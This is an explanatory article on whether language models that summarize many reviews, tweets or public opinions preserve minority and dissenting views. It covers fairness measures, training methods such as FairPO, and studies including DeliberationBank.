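# Faithful aggregation: whether a model that summarizes many inputs preserves minority and dissenting views

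## What it takes to combine many inputs faithfully

Faithful aggregation means combining what many people or AI systems have said into one output without losing or misrepresenting dissenting views. Language models now do much of this work. Online shops use them to summarize customer reviews, public bodies to summarize consultation replies, and developers to merge the answers of several models, including on panels that oversee other AI systems. The model that produces the combined output is the aggregator, and the people or models whose inputs it receives are its contributors.

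In an invented example, ten reviewers assess a new release of a backup program. Seven approve it. Two approve it with conditions, one wanting a finished manual and the other a test on older computers. The tenth reports a serious fault: restoring a backup deletes every file the user has changed since making it. A manager with no time to read the reviews asks a language model for the result.

### Counting, choosing and writing

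An aggregator can use voting, selection or synthesis. Majority voting returns the most frequent answer without using any of the reasoning, and here it returns "approve". (With more than two possible answers, this is strictly a plurality rule, since the winner may have less than half the votes.) Selection passes on one input unchanged, often with the help of a second model that scores the candidates. Synthesis produces a new text that blends the inputs.

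*The Majority is not always right* (2025), which concerns repeated attempts by a model at the same problem, notes that majority voting fails when only a minority of the attempts reach a correct solution. A scoring model that recognises the correct solution can select it instead, but the same paper warns that scoring sometimes adds more errors than it removes.

Counting and selection give the manager only a single verdict or a single review. If the aggregator selects the tenth review, the manager learns about the deleted files but not that the other nine reviewers approved. Synthesis can combine the approvals, the conditions and the fault in one text, but it can also reword what a reviewer wrote, which can introduce errors that counting and selection cannot make.

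Synthesis loses rare material more often than common material. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 100 research questions. A fourth model organised the three answers into notes and wrote a final answer from them, and a fifth graded everything against a list of points that a good answer should contain. The final answers kept 99.1% of the points made by all three models, 85.7% of those made by two and 51.1% of those made by only one. When the fourth model skipped the notes and wrote its answer in one step, it kept 43.7% of the points made by only one model. These figures measure the loss of rare material more than the loss of dissent, because a point that one model made alone may be an extra detail that nobody disputed, but a lone objection is also rare and could be lost in the same way.

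### Representing and deciding

How much such losses matter depends on whether the output is meant to represent the reviewers' views or to decide a question. If the manager wants to know where the reviewers stand, the task is representing. No overall opinion is the correct one, so a good output shows who thinks what and how many hold each view. The task is deciding if the manager wants to know whether the release destroys files. A test could settle that, and a good output gets the answer right no matter how many reviewers missed it.

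Political theorists make a similar distinction. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) describes an old debate over whether political outcomes should be right or fair. Epistemic democrats hold that a best outcome exists independently of any vote, and that voting is a way to find it. Procedural democrats deny that such an outcome exists and hold that following the proper procedure makes an outcome right. The parallel with summaries is loose, because a summary of opinions need not produce a winner, but the theory explains when counting is a good way to decide.

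The central result is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives its two assumptions: each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their errors independently. Under those assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy improves as the group grows. List and Goodin calculate that if each voter has a 60% chance of picking the right one of two options, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The effect reverses when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. By the same calculation, if each voter has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

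The ten reviewers can easily break both assumptions. If none of the seven who approved the program tried restoring a backup over newer files, their approvals are no evidence about that fault, even though they look like seven independent judgments that the program is safe. Adding seventy more reviewers who skipped the same test would not help. The tenth reviewer would then be a correct minority, meaning one or more contributors who are right when most are wrong.

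If a test shows that the tenth reviewer misread the screen, an aggregator whose job is to decide should set the report aside, but one whose job is to represent the reviews should still record that one reviewer made it.

### Four ways to lose an objection

Suppose the manager wants one sentence that represents all the reviewers. Twenty words are enough to do this faithfully: "Seven reviewers approved the release, two approved it with conditions, and one reported that restoring a backup deletes newer files." The following four sentences do not represent the tenth reviewer faithfully.

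| Failure | One-sentence summary |
|---|---|
| Omission | "Most reviewers approved the release, and two attached conditions." |
| Softening | "Nine reviewers approved the release, two of them with conditions, and one suggested another look at the restore function." |
| Distortion | "Nine reviewers approved the release, two of them with conditions, and one complained that restoring a backup is slow." |
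| Inflation | "Reviewers were divided over the release, and several reported that restoring a backup deletes newer files." |

Softening keeps a dissenting point but states it more weakly than its author did. Distortion misstates the point. Inflation presents it as having more support or force than it had.

The sentence that omits the objection contains nothing false, since seven is most of ten and two reviewers did attach conditions. A checker that tests whether the reviews support each statement in the summary will therefore pass it. The same checker should catch the distorted and inflated sentences, because no review calls restoring slow and only one mentions deleted files. It might well pass the softened sentence, since a reviewer who reports a serious fault presumably does want another look.

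For this reason, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, score invented content separately from the treatment of disagreement. Their other scores measure whether a summary includes the contested opinions, keeps each one positive or negative, as its author expressed it, shows openly that people disagree, and accurately conveys how common each view is. They used film reviews, in which critics took opposite sides on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. They worry that summaries "project a consensus that does not exist".

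Omissions are hard to detect even with the source to hand because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, an omission leaves no text in the output to check. Their method swaps one fact in the source for a plausible alternative, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures how far the probability that a language model assigns to the summary falls. The probability should drop if the summary contains the fact and hardly move if it does not. Given one summary with an omission and one without, the method ranked them correctly 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best rival method and 50% for chance. After a correction for edits that merely reworded the source, the figure fell to between 59% and 62%, so a good part of the signal came from wording. The method also needs someone to name the fact in question, so it could not alert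 a manager to deleted files they did not already know about.

LLM judges, language models that score or compare texts, also have trouble detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each containing a sound note and a copy with one error. When the error was an addition or an alteration, eight judge designs scored the faulty copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Telling the judge to check for completeness, asking it eight times, and rewriting its instructions each failed to produce a usable detector of omissions.

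Listing the facts in the consultation first and then looking for each one in the note helped. Two methods that did this flagged 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and raised false alarms on 3% and 6% of the complete ones. That is a real improvement, but it still leaves most omissions undetected. A clinical note condenses one conversation rather than ten opinions, but the same method suits the ten reviewers, whose points can be listed and then checked against the summary.

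All these checks require the source, and the manager has only the output. The sentence "Most reviewers approved the release, and two attached conditions" would have been just as true if eight reviewers had approved outright and two with conditions, so the manager can't tell from it which of the two panels it describes. Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Whom?*, point out that readers form their opinion of a topic from the summary they read. Before asking people to judge whether summaries of tweets were fair, the researchers had them read all 50 tweets in each collection and write down every distinct opinion, which few people who ask for a summary will do.

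### How much space a lone objection is due

Some loss is unavoidable, so the dispute is over what an aggregator should leave out. Ten reviews of 300 words come to 3,000 words, and a 60-word summary has room for one word in fifty. There are also far fewer possible short texts than possible sets of reviews, so many different sets must end up with the same summary.

Researchers discuss faithful aggregation in terms of coverage, meaning how much of an input's content appears in the output. Shandilya and colleagues describe two standards: proportional representation, where each group's share of the summary matches its share of the input, and equal representation, where every group gets the same share. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, use both standards and let users set any other target. Their tests use the proportional standard because,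 in their view, a summary should compress its source while keeping the original distribution. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) favours neither standard and notes that different applications may need different kinds of fairness.

The choice makes a large difference to the tenth reviewer, as a count of sentences shows.

| Position | Reviewers | Proportional share of ten sentences | Proportional share of three sentences | Equal share of three sentences |
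|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 7 | 7 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Approve with conditions | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Serious fault | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Under proportional coverage, a tenth of the contributors get one sentence in a ten-sentence summary, but less than a third of a sentence in a three-sentence one. If the aggregator builds its summary from whole sentences, that share rounds down to zero, and a three-sentence summary that omits the fault is about as proportional as it can be. Equal coverage keeps the objection but gives one reviewer as much room as seven, so a reader who judges support by length will think the reviewers split evenly. The equal share also depends on how someone groups the positions. If the request for a manual and the request for a test count as separate positions, the fault's share drops from a third to a quarter.

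The amount of space a summary gives a view is a poor measure of how many contributors support it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, show that allocating space proportionally works poorly when the inputs repeat one another. A summary that gave seven similar approvals a sentence each would have to repeat itself. A language model can also write "most" or "a few" to cover many contributors in one clause, and Li and colleagues base a formal measure of coverage on this observation. The twenty-word sentence above uses numbers in the same way to show how much support each position has, so the other words can describe what the tenth reviewer found.

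Neither standard accounts for how serious an issue is. A report of deleted files deserves a mention whether it comes from one reviewer in ten or one in a thousand, but a complaint about an icon's colour may not.

### Who counts as a minority

To measure the loss of minority views, researchers have to decide which views count as minority views. A minority input is generally one whose position few contributors share, but studies identify such inputs in different ways. Many sort the inputs into positions, such as support and opposition, and see which is rare. Others ask the contributors. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) counted an opinion as a minority opinion only if the person who wrote it said it was, and then repeated the comparison using software that picks out unusual content. In experiments where models solve problems with known answers, researchers are interested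 in the minority that is correct, which they identify with an answer key.

These definitions can pick out different people, so a result for one need not hold for another. A reviewer who approves the release and then writes only about icon colours has unusual content and a majority stance. The tenth reviewer might not self-identify as a minority, because they don't know that the others missed the fault. Nobody can say whether the tenth reviewer is right until somebody runs the test.

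Software that looks for unusual content, or measures coverage by text similarity, commonly relies on embeddings. A text embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the entry-by-entry products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

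Two texts can score that high and still disagree. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get a high cosine similarity, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) points out, although extra training on examples of negation helps. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check that compares an instruction with its rewritten version and flags any similarity below 0.60. An instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness scored 0.9608 against a rewrite that said to administer it. The check caught none of 56 changes that altered the meaning. It did especially badly when rewrites softened "must" to "should", scoring most of them closer to the original than faithful rewordings.

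Frias used small sets of sentences, and the two best of the study's nine embedding set-ups could tell reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same amount of wording with the original. Shared wording isn't controlled in real summaries, so a similarity score can credit a summary with covering the tenth reviewer's report even when the summary reverses it by saying "restoring a backup keeps newer files".

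## Summaries of reviews, news and tweets

Entailment tests coverage more strictly than similarity does. An entailment model estimates the probability that one text, if true, makes another text true. "The lid leaks every morning" entails "the lid leaks" and contradicts "the lid does not leak", although the three sentences share most of their words. In December 2024, Li and colleagues used such a model to define two fairness measures for summaries of many documents, and used the measures to test thirteen language models. Researchers have since applied them to AI search engines and used them to train fairer summarizers.

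### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

Both measures need a label that assigns each document to a group, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, first splits the summary into simple sentences with one fact each. The method then drops repeated sentences and cuts each document into chunks of up to 100 words. The entailment model estimates the probability that each chunk entails each summary sentence. The method uses the highest value among a document's chunks as the probability that the sentence covers that document.

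Averaging these probabilities over all summary sentences and all documents in group k gives that group's coverage, pₖ. Averaging over all sentences and all documents gives the overall coverage, p. With K groups, the measure for a single summary is:

Equal Coverage = (|p − p₁| + |p − p₂| + … + |p − p_K|) / K

Equal Coverage measures whether a summary sentence is equally likely to cover a typical document from each group. A value of 0 is perfectly fair, and higher values are less fair. Despite its name, the measure does not require a summary to give every group the same amount of space.

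In an invented example, a kettle has six reviews. All four positive reviews say that it boils quickly, and two of them add that it looks good. One negative review complains of a leaking lid and the other of a short cord. We assume the entailment model returns 1 when a review supports a sentence and 0 when it doesn't. Summary A reads: "The kettle boils quickly. It looks good. The lid leaks." Summary B reads: "The kettle boils quickly. The lid leaks. The cord is too short." Each summary has three sentences, so each has 18 pairs of one review and one sentence.

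| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentences | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Coverage of positive reviews | 6 of 12 pairs, or 0.500 | 4 of 12 pairs, or 0.333 |
| Coverage of negative reviews | 1 of 6 pairs, or 0.167 | 2 of 6 pairs, or 0.333 |
| Overall coverage | 7 of 18 pairs, or 0.389 | 6 of 18 pairs, or 0.333 |
| Equal Coverage | (0.111 + 0.222) / 2 = 0.167 | 0 |

Two thirds of the reviews are positive, so Summary A is exactly proportional and Summary B is not. But Summary A omits one reviewer's complaint to fit a second compliment from reviewers it has already covered, while Summary B covers every reviewer. The four positive reviews overlap enough for one sentence to cover them all, but the two complaints need a sentence each. Proportional representation does not account for how many documents a sentence covers.

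Coverage Parity applies to a whole collection of summaries. For each document, it takes the document's own coverage minus the overall coverage of its set. Averaging these differences over every document in the collection that belongs to group k gives cₖ, which is positive if the summaries tend to overrepresent the group and negative if they tend to underrepresent it. Then:

Coverage Parity = (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_K|) / K

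Unlike Equal Coverage, Coverage Parity distinguishes a system that always favours positive reviews from one that favours each side equally often. Suppose a collection contains the kettle with Summary A and a toaster with the same pattern of reviews and coverage. Positive reviews average 0.111 above their set's average and negative reviews 0.222 below it, so Coverage Parity is 0.167. If the toaster's labels are reversed, four of its reviews are negative, two are positive, and the summary favours the negative ones. The average for positive reviews across the collection becomes (4 × 0.111 − 2 × 0.222) / 6 = 0. The average for negative reviews is also 0, so Coverage Parity is 0. Equal Coverage averages 0.167 in both versions of the collection.

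Both of the reversed collection's summaries underrepresent the minority, but Coverage Parity is still perfect because the measure tracks positive and negative labels rather than which side is in the minority. A system that always favoured the majority would get a perfect score of 0 if each side were the majority equally often.

Equal Coverage measures how evenly a summary covers the reviews, not how much it covers, so a summary that covers none of them also scores 0. A strong claim usually entails a weaker version of itself, so an objection can count as covered even if the summary softens it. Like proportional and equal representation, Equal Coverage doesn't account for how serious an issue is, so covering a complaint about an icon can earn as good a score as covering the one about the deleted files.

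### Thirteen models on five kinds of input

Li and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Claude 3 families. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each model summarized 300 sets of documents from each of five datasets, in about 100 words for news and 50 for everything else. The direction of the bias was consistent across models, as this count of the most overrepresented and underrepresented groups shows.

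| Input | Documents per set | Most overrepresented | Most underrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, by sentiment | 8 | Negative (13 models) | Positive (11), neutral (2) |
| Tweets, by ideology | 20 | Left (13) | Centre (13) |
| News, by ideology | 4 to 8 | Right (10), centre (3) | Left (13) |
| Tweets, by stance on a target | 30 | Support (13) | Against (13) |
| News, by stance on a claim | 4 to 8 | Against (13) | Support (13) |

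The same models favoured left-leaning tweets and, mostly, right-leaning news, so the results don't show a consistent political lean. The overall leans were also small, with Coverage Parity ranging from 0.002 to 0.037. Individual summaries were much less balanced than the collections they belonged to, with Equal Coverage ranging from 0.025 to 0.142.

Summaries made of randomly copied sentences scored better on Equal Coverage than every model on four datasets and tied with the best model on the fifth. The comparison somewhat favors random copying, because a copied sentence often covers little beyond its source document, and when coverage is low for every group, the gaps between groups are small too. Even so, the result is no evidence that the models were balancing the groups.

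The most direct evidence on minority views comes from Li and colleagues, who measured how six models covered positive and negative reviews, separating sets dominated by negative reviews from those dominated by positive ones. Five of the six models overrepresented whichever sentiment was dominant. When negative reviews dominated, coverage of positive ones fell 0.034 to 0.077 below the average for the set. When positive reviews dominated, coverage of negative ones fell 0.005 to 0.049 below the average in five models and rose slightly above it in GPT-3.5. Positive reviews therefore lost more coverage when outnumbered than negative reviews did. The researchers had given both kinds of set equal weight in the collection so that favouring the majority would not look like a preference for one label. That was sensible for comparing labels, but it makes the headline Coverage Parity scores a poor measure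 of how models treat minority views.

Larger models were often fairer. This was generally true on Equal Coverage in every family except Llama 3.1. It was also true on Coverage Parity in every family except GPT, where GPT-4 was slightly less fair than GPT-3.5. The fairest model overall was Gemma 2 27B by Equal Coverage, Llama 2 70B by Coverage Parity and GPT-3.5 by proportional representation.

In a newer test, mid-sized models generally beat the largest ones in their family. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) had thirteen models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarize news events that left, centre and right-leaning outlets had all covered. It used five other measures, including the balance of political leanings in the summary and whether the summary kept the sources' attitude towards the people and organisations they named. Centrist views lost out,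 as they had in the earlier test on tweets. Prompting for fairness helped some models but not others, and no intervention fixed the distorted attitudes towards named people and organisations.

Li and colleagues asked people to judge 25 review summaries on which Equal Coverage and proportional representation disagreed, and the judgments matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases. However, the instructions told the judges to work out what share of the distinct positive and negative opinions each summary mentioned, and to call the summary fair if the shares were about equal. That definition is much closer to Equal Coverage than to proportional representation. The experiment therefore shows that Equal Coverage matches its designers' idea of fairness, but not that readers would choose the same standard without those instructions.

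The ranking of the thirteen models usually stayed similar when the researchers replaced the entailment model with either of two alternatives. The exception was Coverage Parity for tweets by ideology, where the original ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking from either alternative (−0.13 and 0.01). Claims about which model treats political tweets most evenly are therefore weakly supported.

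*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) adapted these measures to compare AI search systems' answers with the web pages they cite, using 11,000 real search queries. The answers drew disproportionately on Wikipedia and longer pages, and underused social media posts and negatively framed pages even when they cited them. Summaries of product reviews favored negative material instead, so a bias found in one setting does not reliably predict the bias in another.

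### Training a model to be fairer

Li, who helped design the measures, later used them as a training signal. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) introduced FairPO (Fair Preference Optimization). It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of outputs by making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

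FairPO creates its preference pairs by removing documents from the input. The model first summarizes the full set of documents, and FairPO finds the groups that this summary overrepresents and underrepresents most. The model then writes two more summaries, one with a random 10% of the documents removed, all from the most overrepresented group, and one with 10% removed from the most underrepresented group instead. The summary with the best Equal Coverage score of the three becomes the preferred output, and the one with the worst becomes the rejected output. Removing documents makes the summaries differ more than three random attempts at the same input would, which gives the model a clearer contrast to learn from.

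This corrects individual summaries but not a lean across the whole collection, so FairPO also gives each summary a weight. For any summary S of documents D, let r(S) = β log(π(S|D) / π₀(S|D)), where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β a constant. A positive r means that training has made the summary more likely. If m is r(preferred) − r(rejected), FairPO minimizes:

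σ(−m) × [w_r × r(rejected) − w_c × r(preferred)]

The factor σ(−m) lies between 0 and 1 and is largest for pairs the model still gets wrong. FairPO treats it as fixed at each step. If both weights equal 1, training is the same as in DPO.

The weights depend on two running averages for each group: O, the amount by which recent summaries overrepresented it, and U, the amount by which they underrepresented it. For one group, the weight of a preferred summary is:

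w_c = 2 / (1 + (O/U)ˣ)

The value of x is positive if the summary overrepresents the group and negative if it underrepresents it. If recent summaries have underrepresented negative reviews, so that U is twice O, a preferred summary that overrepresents them (x = 1) gets a weight of 2 / (1 + 0.5), or 1.33. A preferred summary that underrepresents them (x = −1) gets 2 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. The formula for rejected summaries swaps O and U, so training most strongly discourages the rejected summaries that add to the existing imbalance. The final weight is the average over all groups.

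The researchers trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on reviews and two kinds of tweets, with 1,000 sets of documents for each. They compared FairPO with ordinary DPO, a prompt that tells the model how the groups are distributed, and OPTune, which gives more weight to pairs whose Equal Coverage scores differ more. The table gives Equal Coverage, then Coverage Parity, each averaged over the three datasets and multiplied by 100. Lower scores are fairer.

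| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.14 / 1.30 | 5.12 / 1.57 | 5.11 / 1.35 |
| Prompt | 4.80 / 0.79 | 4.68 / 0.88 | 4.78 / 0.65 |
| DPO | 4.72 / 0.94 | 4.39 / 1.03 | 4.46 / 0.62 |
| OPTune | 4.54 / 0.69 | 4.17 / 0.65 | 4.35 / 0.65 |
| FairPO | 4.53 / 0.50 | 4.04 / 0.43 | 4.15 / 0.46 |

FairPO performed best throughout. It cut Coverage Parity, which measures bias across the system's summaries as a whole, by 62% to 73%, but it cut Equal Coverage, which measures bias within individual summaries, by only 12% to 21%. A fifth method, policy gradients, barely helped Llama 3.1 and was too unstable to train on the other two models.

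Removing the weights from FairPO worsened Coverage Parity in all three models. Removing the disturbed inputs worsened Equal Coverage in all three, although it improved Gemma 2's Coverage Parity. Human judges compared 30 pairs of review summaries and found FairPO's fairer than ordinary DPO's in 18 and less fair in 9.

FairPO also improved summary quality, according to an LLM judge that compared summaries from before and after training. The trained models' summaries won more often than they lost on fluency, relevance and factual accuracy for all three models, by margins of 2 to 16 percentage points. Summaries produced by prompting lost to the originals on factual accuracy, by 6 points with Mistral, 24 with Llama 3.1 and 51 with Gemma 2.

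The most serious objection to FairPO is that training requires a group label for every document, so someone must know the groups in advance. Star ratings provide these labels for reviews, but few other collections come with anything similar. The trained model needs no labels when it writes a summary, which is an advantage over a prompt that must state the distribution each time. However, FairPO can only correct imbalances between labelled groups, and it was tested only within the domain it was trained on.

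FairPO helps very small groups less, even when they have labels. To avoid deleting a group completely, it removes documents only from groups that make up more than 10% of a set. In a set of 20 tweets, it never creates a pair by removing documents from a group of one or two, although such groups still affect the Equal Coverage scores. The tenth reviewer of the backup program makes up exactly 10% of the set, so FairPO would not create a pair by removing that review.

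### Merging opinions before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues leave the model unchanged and combine the opinions outside it. Their method borrows from belief merging, a branch of logic for combining sources that contradict one another. They applied it to 914 films with an average of 94 short reviews each.

A large language model first reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about up to seven aspects of the film: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. The merging step then compares each of the 128 possible combinations of seven verdicts with the critics' verdicts, ignoring aspects that a critic didn't mention, and selects the combination with the fewest disagreements. If several tie, it averages them. A language model turns each resulting verdict into a sentence and combines the sentences into a paragraph without seeing the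 reviews.

Aghaebe and colleagues present this as an alternative to majority voting, but with these settings it amounts to a majority vote on each aspect. If seven critics praise the pacing and three criticize it, a positive verdict conflicts with three critics and a negative one with seven. No rule links one aspect to another, so the positive verdict is chosen and the result doesn't reflect the three critics' view. Disagreement is recorded only when there is an exact tie, as a value of 0.5, and the instructions for turning verdicts into sentences explain only the values 1 and 0.

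The reported scores nevertheless look good. GPT-4.1 judged the summaries on a scale of 0 to 10 for qualities that included showing disagreement ("contrast") and conveying how common each view was ("prevalence"). The baseline in this table is Fusion-of-N, which gives the model all the reviews and asks it to combine them.

| Model | Contrast: Fusion-of-N | Contrast: merged first | Prevalence: Fusion-of-N | Prevalence: merged first |
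|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |

Merging greatly improved the two Llama models' summaries, made little difference to the Qwen models' and made GPT-5's worse on both criteria. The Llama models may have improved partly because merging made the task easier. Given all the reviews of one film, both produced programming instructions instead of a summary, but with merging they had only seven short statements to combine. A second baseline, in which the model answered questions about the reviews before summarizing them, scored below 3 for contrast with each of the four models that used it.

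The contrast scores are also hard to explain from the method, since the verdicts record almost no disagreement among critics. The judge most likely gave credit for contrast between a film's strengths and weaknesses. A typical merged summary praises the performances and visuals and faults the plot and pacing, but doesn't describe critics disagreeing about the plot. Aghaebe and colleagues also inspected summaries of 50 films themselves and found that merging suppressed fewer minority views. They had picked those films because the automatic scores differed clearly, so the inspection is weak evidence about films in general.

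GPT-5 and both Qwen models wrote summaries less similar to those by Rotten Tomatoes staff with merging than with Fusion-of-N, while the Llama models' summaries became more similar. BARTScore measures this similarity by estimating how probable the staff's summary is given the model's (closer to zero is better). GPT-5's score fell from −3.32 to −4.44.

Mistakes in the first step end up in the summary, because the model that writes it has no reviews to check against. If 48 critics praise a script and 46 criticize it, misreading two of the favourable reviews turns the verdict negative. When opinion is lopsided, a few misreadings change nothing, but only because the summary would have left out the minority view anyway. The fixed list of aspects causes another kind of loss, because it has no obvious place for some objections, such as that a film misrepresents historical events. Aghaebe and colleagues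 also acknowledge that reviews which skip some aspects leave the merged record incomplete.

*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a related framework that classifies the opinions in the reviews, then gives the model a small sample with the same distribution of opinions. This uses fewer tokens and counters the model's tendency to favour the majority view, but a lone objection reaches the model only if the sample includes it.

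### Counting before summarizing

The merging step already has to count the critics on each side, so passing those counts on would keep the minority visible with little extra work. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested whether a model could do the counting itself. Their frequency-framed prompt asks the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a summary that reflects those numbers. They tried it on five models with sets of eight product reviews and sets of 30 political tweets, split either evenly or three to one.

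Used alone, the counting instruction made a measure of uneven representation 1% to 9% worse in all five models for sets with six positive reviews and two negative ones. Combining it with an instruction to think step by step improved the same measure by 6% to 9% in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, compared with step-by-step prompting alone. In Llama 3 8B, the smallest of the openly available models tested, the combined prompt made the measure 5% worse, but it improved that model's summaries of unevenly split tweets by 3% to 4%.

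One example suggests that size matters because a smaller model may skip the counting step and so not benefit from it. Given eight reviews, the 70B model began by reporting that four were positive and four negative, while the 8B model gave no count and wrote that the product had "mixed reviews".

Summaries were fairer when the prompt supplied the true counts than when any model had to find them, so counting errors explain part of the remaining unfairness. As with FairPO, someone must name the groups first. The study scored fairness by proportional representation, which is how each summary divided its text between the two sides. It did not measure whether the summaries stated the counts.

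## Summaries of public opinions in DeliberationBank

Replies to a public consultation rarely come with group labels, and people on the same side may have different reasons, so an alternative to comparing groups is to ask each person whether a summary reflects their views. Zhu, Yang and colleagues did this in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025, revised February 2026). They collected opinions and ratings in a dataset called DeliberationBank, trained a model called DeliberationJudge to predict the ratings, and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. The summaries scored slightly lower on representing minority opinions than on representing others, though some of the difference may come from the opinions themselves or from the judge.

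### Opinions and ratings

The researchers asked ten questions, each to a different group of 300 people recruited as a representative sample of the United States. Five questions had two opposing sides and five were open-ended.

| Two-sided questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|
| Will the Trump administration's tariffs have a positive or negative impact? | How has AI changed your life? |
| Should the government provide basic health insurance for everyone? | What do you think of tipping, and how would you change it? |
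| Should the government have the power to enforce vaccination and quarantine in severe epidemics? | What do you think of Trump's decision to cut academic funding? |
| Should the government accept more refugees? | What do you think of internet influencing becoming a recognized profession? |
| Should social media users have to post under their real names? | What do you think of how quickly new smartphones and other electronics replace old ones? |

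Five models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) then summarized sets of different sizes drawn from these 3,000 opinions. Each model summarized each set three times, for a total of 750 summaries.

A further 4,500 people judged the summaries, six per summary. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: how well it reflected their perspective (representativeness), how much useful information it gave (informativeness), how balanced it was (neutrality), and whether they would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions (policy approval). They also compared it with a second summary on the same four dimensions.

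None of these raters had contributed to the summaries, so a high rating for representativeness means that a rater found their own view in a summary of other people's opinions, presumably because somebody else had expressed it. This is a sensible measure if a few hundred replies are supposed to represent a whole public, but it is less direct evidence of whether a summary preserves contributors' own points.

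### How DeliberationJudge produces a score

DeliberationJudge is a trained version of DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model suited to scoring text rather than writing it. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and outputs four scores between 0 and 1, one for each dimension. The input doesn't include the other opinions behind the summary, so the judge can estimate whether the summary reflects that person's view, but not whether it gives the view too much or too little space.

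The researchers trained the judge on 3,600 of the annotations and tested it on the other 900. They kept the ratings on their scale of 1 to 5 and spread the comparisons over a wider scale of −1 to 7. They then converted every raw label y to the range from 0 to 1:

score = (y + 1) / 8

A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, so one step on the rating scale is worth 0.125.

Training used the Huber loss, which equals half the squared error up to a threshold and grows more slowly beyond it, which limits the influence of extreme labels. The threshold was 1 and all scores lie between 0 and 1, so no error could exceed it, and training in effect minimized squared error. A model trained this way predicts close to the average when its input leaves the rating uncertain, so its scores should vary less than people's ratings do.

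On the test annotations, the judge's scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.48. The best general-purpose model in the same comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. Giving GPT-5 five worked examples narrowed the gap on representativeness, where it reached 0.42 and the judge reached 0.50.

The judge is also much faster, taking about 0.03 seconds per score, while most of the general-purpose models took more than 8 seconds. Speed matters because the researchers scored every summary against every opinion that went into it. With 18 models, ten questions, eleven input sizes and three summaries for each combination, there were 696,600 opinion-summary pairs to score. Scoring them one after another would take about six hours with the judge and more than two months at 8 seconds each.

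### Eighteen models and up to 300 inputs

The 18 summarizing models were GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Grok versions that newer ones have since replaced. They were instructed to write an overall summary, leave out the number of participants, and give any statistics as percentages. They were not asked to include minority views, so the results describe their default behavior.

Averaged over all four dimensions, scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. These correspond to about 3.4 and 4.0 out of 5 on the original rating scale. Larger Qwen3 models generally scored higher than smaller ones, though not with every increase in size. Scores were higher on questions where opinions were concentrated, such as tipping and real names online, than on the question about influencers, where opinions were more scattered.

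The average score rose as the number of inputs grew from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models fail to use larger sets of opinions. Another possible explanation is that a hundred opinions already contain most of the common views on a question, in which case even a perfect summarizer would gain little from another two hundred.

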